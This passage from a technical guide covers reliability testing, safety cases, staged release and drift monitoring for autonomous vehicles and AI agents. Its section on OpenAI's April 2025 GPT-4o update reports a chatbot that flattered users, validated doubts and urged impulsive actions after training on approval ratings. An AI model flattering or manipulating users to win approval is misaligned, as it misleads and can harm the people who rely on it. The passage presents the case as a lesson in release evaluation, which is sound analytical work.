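### What earlier evidence can add

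The 3/n rule uses only the test results, but engineers usually know more about a system than that. They can include this knowledge by using Bayesian statistics. They start with a prior, which describes how probable each failure rate seems before the test, and update it with the results.

Littlewood and Strigini begin with an observer who has no prior knowledge, represented by giving every failure rate equal weight. After t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of surviving another t hours is

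t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t).

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 hours and a 9 per cent chance of lasting another 10,000. To have an even chance of lasting another billion hours, it must already have run for a billion without failing.

A favourable prior helps, but most of the final confidence may then come from the prior rather than the test. Suppose a program must have an even chance of surviving a million hours, and the team can test it for only 1,000. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, the observer meets this requirement after a clean test only by starting with a 46 per cent belief that the program would survive that long. The test adds four percentage points. A good development record or a mathematical proof can justify some prior confidence, but they argue that such evidence is rarely strong enough to justify as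 much as is needed.

Both researchers later helped develop the main response to this problem, conservative Bayesian inference. Engineers have to justify only a few statements about the prior. Of all the priors that fit those statements, the method uses the one that gives the least favourable conclusion, so nobody can improve the result by choosing a convenient prior.

For example, suppose that evidence from design reviews and simulation justifies 90 per cent confidence that a robotaxi's death rate is at most a tenth of the human rate, λ. The worst case puts that 90 per cent at exactly a tenth of λ, because lower rates would make a clean test more likely. It puts the other 10 per cent just above λ, where an unsafe car has its best chance of passing. After m miles without a death, the confidence that the car is at least as safe as a human driver is

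0.9 × exp(−0.1λm) ÷ [0.9 × exp(−0.1λm) + 0.1 × exp(−λm)].

With the death rate that Kalra and Paddock used, this reaches 95 per cent confidence after about 76 million miles instead of 275 million. But if the evidence justifies only 50 per cent prior confidence, the team needs 300 million miles. That is more than the 3/n rule requires, because the worst-case assumptions add more miles than the prior evidence removes.

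The reply therefore works better for some claims than for others. Dividing the required mileage by 3.6 could save a robotaxi company a year or more of driving. But for a limit of one failure in a billion hours, the same reduction still leaves 830 million hours of testing.

Prior evidence that a program has no faults at all can support a stronger claim. If engineers can justify 90 per cent confidence that it has none, then after 1,000 hours without a failure the program has at least a 93 per cent chance of surviving another 10,000, whatever its failure rate would be if it did have faults. The observer without prior knowledge put that chance at 9 per cent. This might be a reasonable argument for a short program with a checked proof, but it doesn't apply to a pedestrian detector that is known to miss some pedestrians.

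The method also protects only against a badly shaped prior. If an overconfident team supplied the 90 per cent figure, the result will be too optimistic. That figure still needs the scientific basis that Littlewood and Strigini originally demanded.

They also suggested designing systems that rely less on the software. They cite UK nuclear guidance that safety assessments should never assume a failure probability below one in 10,000 demands for critical software. By the 3/n rule, demonstrating that probability takes 30,000 trials without a failure, and separate safety mechanisms have to provide the rest of the protection.

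### Systems that are quick to test

Butler and Finelli found one exception to their pessimism. A system that receives few inputs in service may process them much faster in a test. The expected time to the first failure is approximately

R × K × t ÷ P,

where R is the time to test one input, K the number of inputs per hour in service, t the length of the mission in hours and P the permitted probability of failure. For a one-in-a-billion risk over ten hours and a tenth of a second per test, they obtained these times:

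| Inputs in service | Expected test time |
|---|---|
| 10 a second | 1.14 million years |
| 1 a minute | 1,900 years |
| 1 an hour | 31.7 years |
| 1 a day | 1.32 years |
| 1 a month | 16 days |

The exception does not help with flight controls, which read about ten or more inputs a second. Butler and Finelli also warn that slow systems usually take longer to process each input, which cancels much of the advantage.

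Testers can avoid that problem with a language model by querying many copies in parallel. Suppose a model reads one inspection report a day from a dam and decides whether to call an engineer. If each answer takes ten seconds, 10,000 copies can produce 1,000 answers a second. The 3 million failure-free answers needed to support a failure rate of one in a million would take 50 minutes, and the 3 billion needed for one in a billion would take 35 days.

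Finding enough reports is harder. Daily reports from one dam over 50 years total only about 18,000. Even for the weaker claim, testers would have to generate the other 2.98 million, and the result would apply to real reports only to the extent that the generated ones contain the same problems in the same proportions.

Someone also has to judge the answers, and at a minute each, 3 million answers take 50,000 hours. An automatic judge is faster, but if it wrongly rejects one good answer in 10,000, people will have 300 false alarms to check. If it randomly overlooks a tenth of real failures, the upper bound rises only from 3/n to about 3.3/n. The test becomes much weaker if the judge makes the same mistakes as the model, because it may then overlook nearly all of the model's failures.

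Parallel testing makes it practical to support claims about the reliability of a single answer, but the risk of failure grows with the number of answers a service gives. A chatbot that fails once in a million answers and gives 100 million answers a day will fail about 100 times a day. Even at one failure in a billion, it will fail about every ten days.

### When trials depend on one another

Because new prompts are scarce and rerunning old ones is easy, testers often run the same prompts many times. A hundred prompts run 100 times each give 10,000 results, but the results for any one prompt tend to be alike, because a model that misinterprets a prompt once will probably do so again.

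The within-prompt correlation, ρ (rho), measures this similarity. It is 0 when every prompt has the same chance of success and 1 when each prompt either always succeeds or always fails. Agents A, B and C from the previous section each succeeded in 90 per cent of runs, but their correlations are 0, 0.11 and 1 respectively.

With m runs per prompt and N runs in total, the effective sample size is

N ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × ρ].

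The effective sample size is the number of independent trials that would estimate the average success rate equally well. If ρ is 0.3, the 10,000 runs are equivalent to 10,000 ÷ 30.7, or about 326, independent trials. For a model that succeeds 90 per cent of the time, the standard error is about 1.7 percentage points, but a tester who assumed the runs were independent would report 0.3 percentage points.

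| Prompts | Runs per prompt | Total runs | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 270 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 326 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 2,703 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

Running the same prompts more times soon stops helping. With this correlation, 100 prompts can never be worth more than 333 independent trials, however many times each is run. The team would learn far more by spreading the same 10,000 runs over 1,000 prompts, with ten runs each. Repetition is still necessary for measuring consistency, and the reduction applies only when the team wants to generalise to prompts it has not tried. If the claim concerns only the original 100 prompts, all 10,000 runs count.

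When a test finds no failures, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound on the failure rate of 0.03 per cent for 10,000 independent trials and about 0.9 per cent for 326. But such a test gives no information about ρ, so the tester has to take it from other tests or assume the worst case, in which each prompt either always fails or never does. In that case, 100 prompts with no failures show only that the failure rate is probably below 3 per cent, however often the team runs them.

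### Disengagements in California

Failures also cluster once a system is in service, for instance when a week of bad weather affects a whole fleet. Pan and colleagues show how such clustering can change a conclusion. They use reports of 479 disengagements, in which a test car leaves autonomous mode, from four companies testing on California's public roads between December 2017 and November 2019.

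For each company, they modelled the number of disengagements in a month as

expected events = miles driven × exp(α + βt),

where t is the month, α sets the starting rate and β the monthly trend. A negative β means that disengagements per mile are falling, which is reliability growth measured in the field.

In a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts, events occur independently and the variance equals the mean. The variance of Waymo's monthly counts around the fitted trend was 2.03 times as large as in a Poisson distribution. Pan and colleagues corrected for this by multiplying the standard error of β by the square root of 2.03, which raised it from 0.011 to 0.016.

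The intervals below follow from their corrected standard errors.

| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Estimated change per month | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | −2.1% | −5.1% to +1.0% |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | −7.0% | −9.1% to −4.7% |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | −13.6% | −20.4% to −6.2% |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | +0.8% | −3.6% to +5.5% |

Waymo had the most disengagements but the lowest rate, because it drove the most miles. Its estimated trend would reduce the rate by more than a third over the two years, but after the correction the trend is not distinguishable from zero. Even before the correction, the interval included zero, though only just. Cruise and Pony AI still show a clear improvement after it. Pan and colleagues conclude that the right decision for Waymo's data was to keep monitoring and not to report progress.

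The correction widens the interval but doesn't explain the extra variation, which could come from changes in routes or in the mix of cars. In a separate analysis, Min and colleagues (2022) modelled individual vehicles and found reliability growth for some manufacturers. Both analyses use disengagements rather than crashes. A safety driver who takes over early adds a disengagement even though the car might have coped. If a car drives through a hazard and nobody takes over, only the miles are counted, which makes the disengagement rate look better.

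## Deciding on release and monitoring the system in service

A robotaxi company may finish its tests with 30 million miles of driving records, 300 staged encounters on a track, a set of fault injection results and the opinions of several experienced drivers. No formula combines these kinds of evidence, so someone has to explain how they fit together and whether they are enough.

Engineers write an assurance case to argue that a system is acceptable for a stated use. When the claim is about safety, they call it a safety case. The main claim names the system, its use and the limit it must meet. The argument divides this claim into smaller ones and explains why together they are enough to support it. Each smaller claim rests on evidence and on assumptions, which the team believes but has not tested. A good case also lists the findings that would defeat each claim. Engineers often draw the case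 as a tree. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a project that built such a case for an underwater vehicle that inspects pipes and cables.

### A safety case for a new city

Suppose the company wants to open a service in a city with trams and heavy rain, neither of which its cars have driven in or around before. It claims that version 12 of its software will cause no more than 0.2 serious-injury crashes per million miles there, the rate for local human drivers.

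| Smaller claim | Evidence | Assumption | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car is safe on ordinary streets | Version 12 drove 30 million miles in two other cities without a serious-injury crash | Ordinary streets in the new city are no harder | More minor crashes or hard braking per mile than in the other cities |
| **The car is safe around trams (weakest link)** | 300 track runs without a collision | The staged encounters are as hard as real ones | A collision, or a kind of encounter that the track runs left out |
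| The car stops safely when rain exceeds its limit | 500 simulated storms, all detected in time | Simulated rain affects the sensors as real rain does | A car that keeps driving in rain beyond the limit |
| Remote staff can help many cars at once | A drill with 5,000 requests in an hour | Real requests take no longer to answer | A queue of cars waiting in traffic |

By the 3/n rule, 30 million miles without a serious crash gives an upper bound of 0.1 serious crashes per million miles, half the limit. The 300 tram runs give an upper bound of a 1 per cent chance of collision per encounter. If a car has 50 difficult encounters with trams in a million miles, and every collision with a tram causes a serious injury, the rate of serious crashes with trams alone could be as high as 0.5 per million miles, well over the limit for all serious crashes together.

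The company could stage 1,500 encounters with trams. If none ended in a collision, the bound for trams would fall to 0.1 per million miles, and the two bounds together would just meet the limit. Or it could narrow the claim and keep its cars off streets with trams at first. More driving in the other two cities would not help, because they have no trams.

A case that depends on several claims can be doubtful even when each claim is well supported. If the company is 95 per cent confident in each of the four smaller claims, its confidence that all four are true may be as low as 80 per cent.

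### What the standards cover

The published standards cover different kinds of failure. ISO 26262, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), covers hazards caused by malfunctions in road vehicles, such as an electrical fault that disables the brakes. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), usually called ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise although nothing has broken, because the specification is incomplete or the system does not perform well enough. The Waymo car that detected a flood and drove into it fits the description in ISO 21448.

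*Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) extends both standards to learned components. It has clauses on data, safety analysis, measures during operation and approval after retraining. Its introduction states that uses of AI vary too much, and the technology changes too fast, for detailed requirements to make the remaining risk acceptably low. It therefore concentrates on principles for building an assurance argument for each project.

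UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), known as UL 4600, covers the safety case for the whole vehicle, including any infrastructure, services and support processes that its safety depends on. For the flooded road, that could include the weather service and the maps. The publisher, UL Standards & Engagement, expects the safety case for a fleet to address thousands of questions, such as what happens when mud covers a sensor. UL 4600 gives criteria for judging a safety case but does not prescribe its form, according to Safe Autonomy's *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*. Its scope section describes the requirements as necessary but possibly not sufficient. The standard also leaves out how well a person supervises the car, which was a large part of the problem at Tempe.

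*Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) says that ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 are not enough by themselves for highly automated vehicles, and that UL 4600 complements them. In the United States, the proposed BUILD America 250 Act would require makers of self-driving trucks in interstate commerce to establish a safety case.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) wants the amount of evidence to depend on the risk and on how far people rely on the system. For instance, a program that sorts maintenance reports may not need formal qualification if engineers independently check every output, but it does if they act on its output without checking. EASA (2026) suggests that regulators ask about the system's operating limits, whether the evidence covers abnormal conditions and edge cases, how the operator will detect degraded performance after release,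 and whether people can realistically perform the role they are given.

The US Air Force's master plans for testing set thresholds and decision points. Like an assurance case, they specify the required evidence in advance, but they are mainly schedules of tests and decisions.

Most of these documents are changing. ISO's *Véhicules routiers — Sécurité de la fonction attendue* lists a second edition of ISO 21448 as an approved project, and ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* belongs to a new series on the same subject as ISO/PAS 8800. Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* that a second proposal would apply the agency's general framework to particular areas of aviation. EUROCAE's *WG 114* page listed ED-324, an industry standard for aircraft equipment with machine learning, as still a draft, with a target date of December 31, 2026.

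| Document | Latest edition | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UL 4600 | Third, March 2023 | Current |
| ISO 21448 | First, June 2022 | Current, with a second edition in preparation |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | First, December 2024 | Current, but due for revision; ISO registered Part 2 of the new series on October 7, 2026 |
| EASA concept paper on AI | Issue 2, March 2024 | Guidance; EASA released a proposed Issue 3 for comment in June 2026 |
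| EASA specifications on AI trustworthiness | Proposal, November 2025 | Not yet binding |
| US Air Force master plans | One for each system | Established practice when the National Academies reviewed it in 2023 |

### Authors who look only for support

The company that writes a safety case usually wants to release the system. Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, has criticised safety cases because people who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that supports their argument. She would rather have engineers look for ways it is unsafe. The robotaxi company could, without saying anything false, open its case with 30 million clean miles and put the 300 tram runs in an appendix.

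The best-known example is the loss of a British Nimrod patrol aircraft, which caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious dangers. The people who prepared the safety case had widely assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway. The project's independent adviser did not prevent these mistakes.

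Defenders of safety cases reply that the people who write a safety case should not judge it. UL 4600 specifies both a self-assessment and an independent one, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* reported that under the first edition, the independent assessor could be an employee of the company. An employee may know the system better than an outsider, but may also find it harder to delay a launch.

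Independence also helps little if reviewers read only what the authors chose to include. Reviewers need the raw results and time to run their own tests. They also need to record their search for counter-evidence, including the attempts that found nothing. The record should state what they tried, what result would have counted against the claim, and what they found. "Ran 400 tram encounters in rain at dusk; the car braked late in three" is much more useful than "no concerns".

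A company can plant flaws in the draft case to estimate how thorough the reviewers' search is. Suppose it plants 20, and the reviewers find 14 of them along with 21 real flaws. If real flaws are as easy to find as planted ones, the reviewers found about 70 per cent of the real ones too, so there were about 30 and nine remain. Real flaws are often harder to find, because people plant the kinds of flaw they already know to look for, so nine is probably an underestimate.

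### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had conflicting evidence when deciding whether to release its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT. The released version flattered users excessively. It also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to the company's earlier *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

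The update combined changes meant to make better use of users' feedback, the model's memory of past conversations and newer data. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals, the scores that determine which answers training reinforces. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The ratings probably added to the effect, because users sometimes favour answers that agree with them.

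Before the launch, OpenAI's offline tests, which use fixed sets of questions, generally looked good, especially those for behaviour. But no test in the release process measured flattery, although the Model Spec, the company's written rules for its models, discourages it.

OpenAI had also run an A/B test, giving the new version to a small share of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. Those users seemed to like it. But some of the expert testers who talk to each model before release said its behaviour felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. The testers' instructions did not specifically mention flattery, although people at the company had been discussing that risk for some time.

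OpenAI had to choose between favourable numbers and the testers' subjective impressions. It launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked. OpenAI's A/B tests use thumbs ratings among other measures, and the update had also trained the model on them. If the model had learned to win approval by flattering people, it should have done well on that measure, so the training and the test could fail for the same reason.

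The release began on Thursday, April 24, and reached everyone the next day. OpenAI monitored the model for two days, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. This quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday the company began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

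The programmer Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was letting automated tests and A/B tests overrule its expert testers. The testers were right in this case, but OpenAI did not publish how often they had felt uneasy about updates that turned out well. If testers feel uneasy before most launches, blocking a launch whenever they do would stop most updates. A company can instead respond to their unease with a short, specific test. For example, it could give the old and new versions 200 prompts in which a user proposes a bad plan, and count how often each version approves. This would have taken much less time than withdrawing the update.

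OpenAI said it would add tests for flattery and start treating issues such as deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B results were good. It would also give more weight to hands-on testing and, in some cases, let volunteers try a model before release. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle, and it promised to announce even small updates in future, along with their known limitations.

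### Releasing in stages

A slower release would have exposed fewer people to the flattery, but it would have revealed the problem only if OpenAI had measured something besides approval at each stage. In a staged release, a team gives the new version to a small share of users or places, checks the results and then expands. How long each stage should last depends on how many failures the team can expect to see.

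Suppose an airline's agent handles 50,000 requests a day and seriously fails on one in 1,000, and a new version fails twice as often. Suppose also, for simplicity, that staff discover every failure. If 1 per cent of requests go to the new version, it handles 3,500 in a week and should fail about seven times, compared with 3.5 for the old version on the same number of requests. A rule to stop at seven failures would catch the worse version only 55 per cent of the time. It would also stop 6.5 per cent of versions that were no worse than the old one.

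At 10 per cent of requests, the worse version is expected to cause 70 failures in a week and the current version 35, and chance is unlikely to hide the difference. The airline can therefore use a week at 1 per cent to look for very large problems and a week at 10 per cent to compare failure rates. If it skipped both stages, the worse version would cause about 350 extra failures in its first week.

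The team should assign requests to the two versions at random, so that a storm or a holiday affects both equally. It should write down beforehand which results will stop the release, and practise restoring the old version. A staged release can still miss a problem, as Anthropic's missed the faults that degraded Claude.

Before release, a robotaxi company can run the new software on the car's sensor data while the old software drives, so nobody depends on the new version. Engineers then compare the two versions' decisions. This can reveal that the new version would have braked late, but not how other drivers would have responded to it.

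### Detecting drift

After a full release, the conditions in which the software operates may change even if the software doesn't. Drift detection compares recent data with data from a period when the system worked well. The data can describe inputs, such as the share of customers who write in Spanish, or results, such as the share of refunds that customers dispute. Input data is available immediately, but a change in it may be harmless. Disputes are better evidence of failure, but they may arrive weeks later.

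A common method is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which can detect a small change that persists. Each day, the team updates a running total:

new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + z − 0.5),

where z is how far the day's figure lies above its normal average, in standard deviations. The alarm sounds when the total reaches a chosen limit.

Suppose the airline's agent normally hands 8 per cent of requests to a person, with a daily standard deviation of one percentage point. Over five days the figure is 9, 9.5, 8, 10 and 10 per cent, and the total is 0.5, 1.5, 1, 2.5 and 4. With a limit of 4, the alarm sounds on the fifth day, although no day was more than two standard deviations above normal. A second total can detect decreases in the same way.

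Choosing the limit involves trading off false alarms against delay. The table compares two limits with a simpler rule that raises an alarm when a single day's value is more than three standard deviations from normal. The figures are averages and assume that daily values are independent and follow a bell curve.

| Rule | Days between false alarms | Days to detect a shift of half a standard deviation | Days to detect a shift of one | Days to detect a shift of two |
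|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM, limit 4 | 168 | 27 | 8 | 3 |
| CUSUM, limit 5 | 465 | 38 | 10 | 4 |
| Single day | 370 | 155 | 44 | 6 |

Raising the limit from 4 to 5 removes nearly two-thirds of the false alarms but delays detection of a one-standard-deviation shift by two days. At 50,000 requests a day, the agent would handle about 100,000 more requests before anyone noticed the shift.

Teams usually watch many figures, which multiplies false alarms. Fifty independent monitors with a limit of 5 would produce one about every nine days, and staff who investigate that often may start to ignore the alarms. The real rate may differ, because consecutive days in service are often alike. Pan and colleagues warn that such dependence undermines standard methods for detecting change. A team can estimate the real rate by running the monitor on several months of old records.

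### Falling back on a simpler system

An alarm that takes days is too slow for a car or a drone. Engineers can add a runtime monitor, which checks the system while it operates and switches control to a simpler fallback when it detects danger. The fallback only has to do one thing, such as stop or land, so engineers can verify it far more thoroughly than the learned system.

Farrell and colleagues describe a drone that inspects underground mines, where satellite navigation does not work and the drone can lose its signal. When that happens, it retraces its path and lands. This manoeuvre still needed a hazard analysis, because the drone could hit a wall or a person, or in the worst case start a fire or an explosion. In another case study, of a robot arm for capturing space debris, runtime monitors detected injected faults. The physical tests also revealed problems with requirements that had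 appeared to be met in simulation.

A fallback adds some risk. Suppose a learned controller would cause 100 accidents in a million hours. A monitor detects 95 per cent of the dangerous situations and triggers a fallback landing, which prevents an accident in 99 per cent of those, leaving about six accidents. But the monitor also raises a false alarm once every 100 hours, or 10,000 times in a million hours, and one unnecessary landing in 1,000 causes an accident. That adds ten accidents, for a total of 16. The fallback still prevents most accidents, but false alarms cause more than half of those that remain, so the engineers would gain more from reducing false alarms than from detecting the last 5 per cent of dangerous situations.

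These figures assume that the monitor does not fail for the same reason as the controller. Such shared failures also make it difficult to detect when a car has left its operating envelope. The fallback must also be safe where it is used. Landing is sensible in an empty tunnel, but a car that stops on a railway crossing is in more danger than one that keeps moving. An airline's agent can fall back to a fixed form that collects the customer's request for a person to handle, provided there are enough people to handle the requests when every conversation switches to the form at once.

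### Reporting and correcting failures

Engineers have long used a failure reporting, analysis and corrective action system (FRACAS) to learn from failures in service. The team records each failure, looks for its cause, makes a correction and tests whether the correction works. For an AI system, each failure report should include the exact configuration, the conditions, the severity class, the level at which the failure arose and the exposure.

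Suppose the airline receives 12 complaints about wrong refunds in June and 18 in July, while the number of requests the agent handles rises from 60,000 to 120,000. Complaints fall from 2 to 1.5 per 10,000 requests, although the higher count makes the agent seem to be getting worse. Pan and colleagues want public registries of AI incidents to include data on usage, such as the number of systems in use and their task-hours or tool calls.

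Complaints also miss silent failures. The airline can estimate how many by having people check 1,000 randomly chosen requests from July. If they find four wrong refunds, there were probably about 480 in the whole month, and customers reported fewer than one in 25. Because the sample contains only four failures, the true total could be from about 130 to 1,200, but even the lowest figure is seven times the number of complaints.

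Complaints can rise because there are more failures or because more people report them, for instance after a news story. The random sample helps tell these apart because it does not depend on anyone complaining.

The team should first reproduce the failure in a test, then correct it and run the same test again. If the failure did not occur in the test before the correction, its absence afterwards does not show that the correction worked. The team can then add the test to the permanent set that every later version has to pass. Confirming that a rare failure has been corrected also takes time in service. If it occurred once in 10,000 requests, the agent must handle 30,000 without a recurrence before the team can be 95 per cent confident that the rate has fallen at all.

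Each report should also prompt a review of the assurance case. The *Voluntary Safety Self Assessment* (2026) of Motional, a robotaxi developer, uses the term "safety performance indicators" for the measurements involved and "Safety Review Board" for the people. In the assurance case for the new city, one indicator could be how often the cars brake hard near trams. If they did so twice as often as expected from the track tests, the company would have reason to doubt the assumption that staged encounters are as hard as real ones, even if there had been no crash. It could then take its cars off tram streets while it investigated.

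### What to retest after a change

A correction also changes the system, so some of the earlier evidence may no longer apply. What to retest first depends on what changed.

| Change to the airline's agent | How earlier evidence can stop applying | What to retest first |
|---|---|---|
| New model | Any answer may differ | All tests for critical failures, then a random sample of the rest |
| New line in the prompt, "keep answers short" | The agent leaves out a condition of the fare | Questions whose correct answer includes conditions or warnings |
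| Payment service switches from dollars to cents | The agent reads a $2 fee as $200 | Every task that uses the payment service |
| New page of fare rules | The search still finds the old page as well | Questions that either page answers |

If the airline uses its model through a supplier's service, the supplier may change the model. The airline should request a fixed version where one is available, and run a small set of tests every day to detect unannounced changes.

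The assurance case helps the team choose what to retest because it links each piece of evidence to a claim. If the robotaxi company replaces its pedestrian detector, the 30 million miles were driven with the old one, and the team needs to repeat the tram runs. The drill for remote staff may also need repeating, because the cars will request help more often if the new detector is uncertain more often. The team therefore has to consider what depends on each changed part, as well as what the part does.

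Suppose the airline has 12,000 tests and time to run 3,000 after a change to the prompt. It could run 1,000 that cover critical failures and past incidents, 1,000 that the change seems likely to affect, and 1,000 chosen at random from the other 10,000 to look for side effects the team did not expect. If the random group contains no new failures, the 3/n rule suggests that the change broke at most about 30 of those 10,000.

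A team does best to run the old and new versions on the same tests and compare the results test by test. Suppose each version fails 40 of 2,000 tests, but only ten failures are common to both. The failure rate has not changed, yet the new version fails 30 tests that the old one passed. Some of this difference may be ordinary variation between runs, so the team should also run the old version twice. If those two runs differ almost as much, the 30 new failures are weak evidence that the change caused harm. If they agree on nearly every test, engineers should examine all 30 failures, starting with the most severe.

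A fixed set of tests gradually loses its value, because engineers keep correcting the system until it passes them. The team should keep some tests hidden from the engineers who correct the system and regularly add new ones drawn from cases seen in service.

Agents that learn in service are harder to retest because they can change without a release. An agent that saves lessons from its conversations, for example, changes slightly with each one. Pan and colleagues recommend treating each lasting change as a repair with its own version number, and having a person confirm any consequential one. If an agent saves 50 lessons a day, the team cannot test them one at a time, but it can queue them and add them once a week as a single tested update. The agent will then repeat some mistakes for up to a week after learning how to avoid them.
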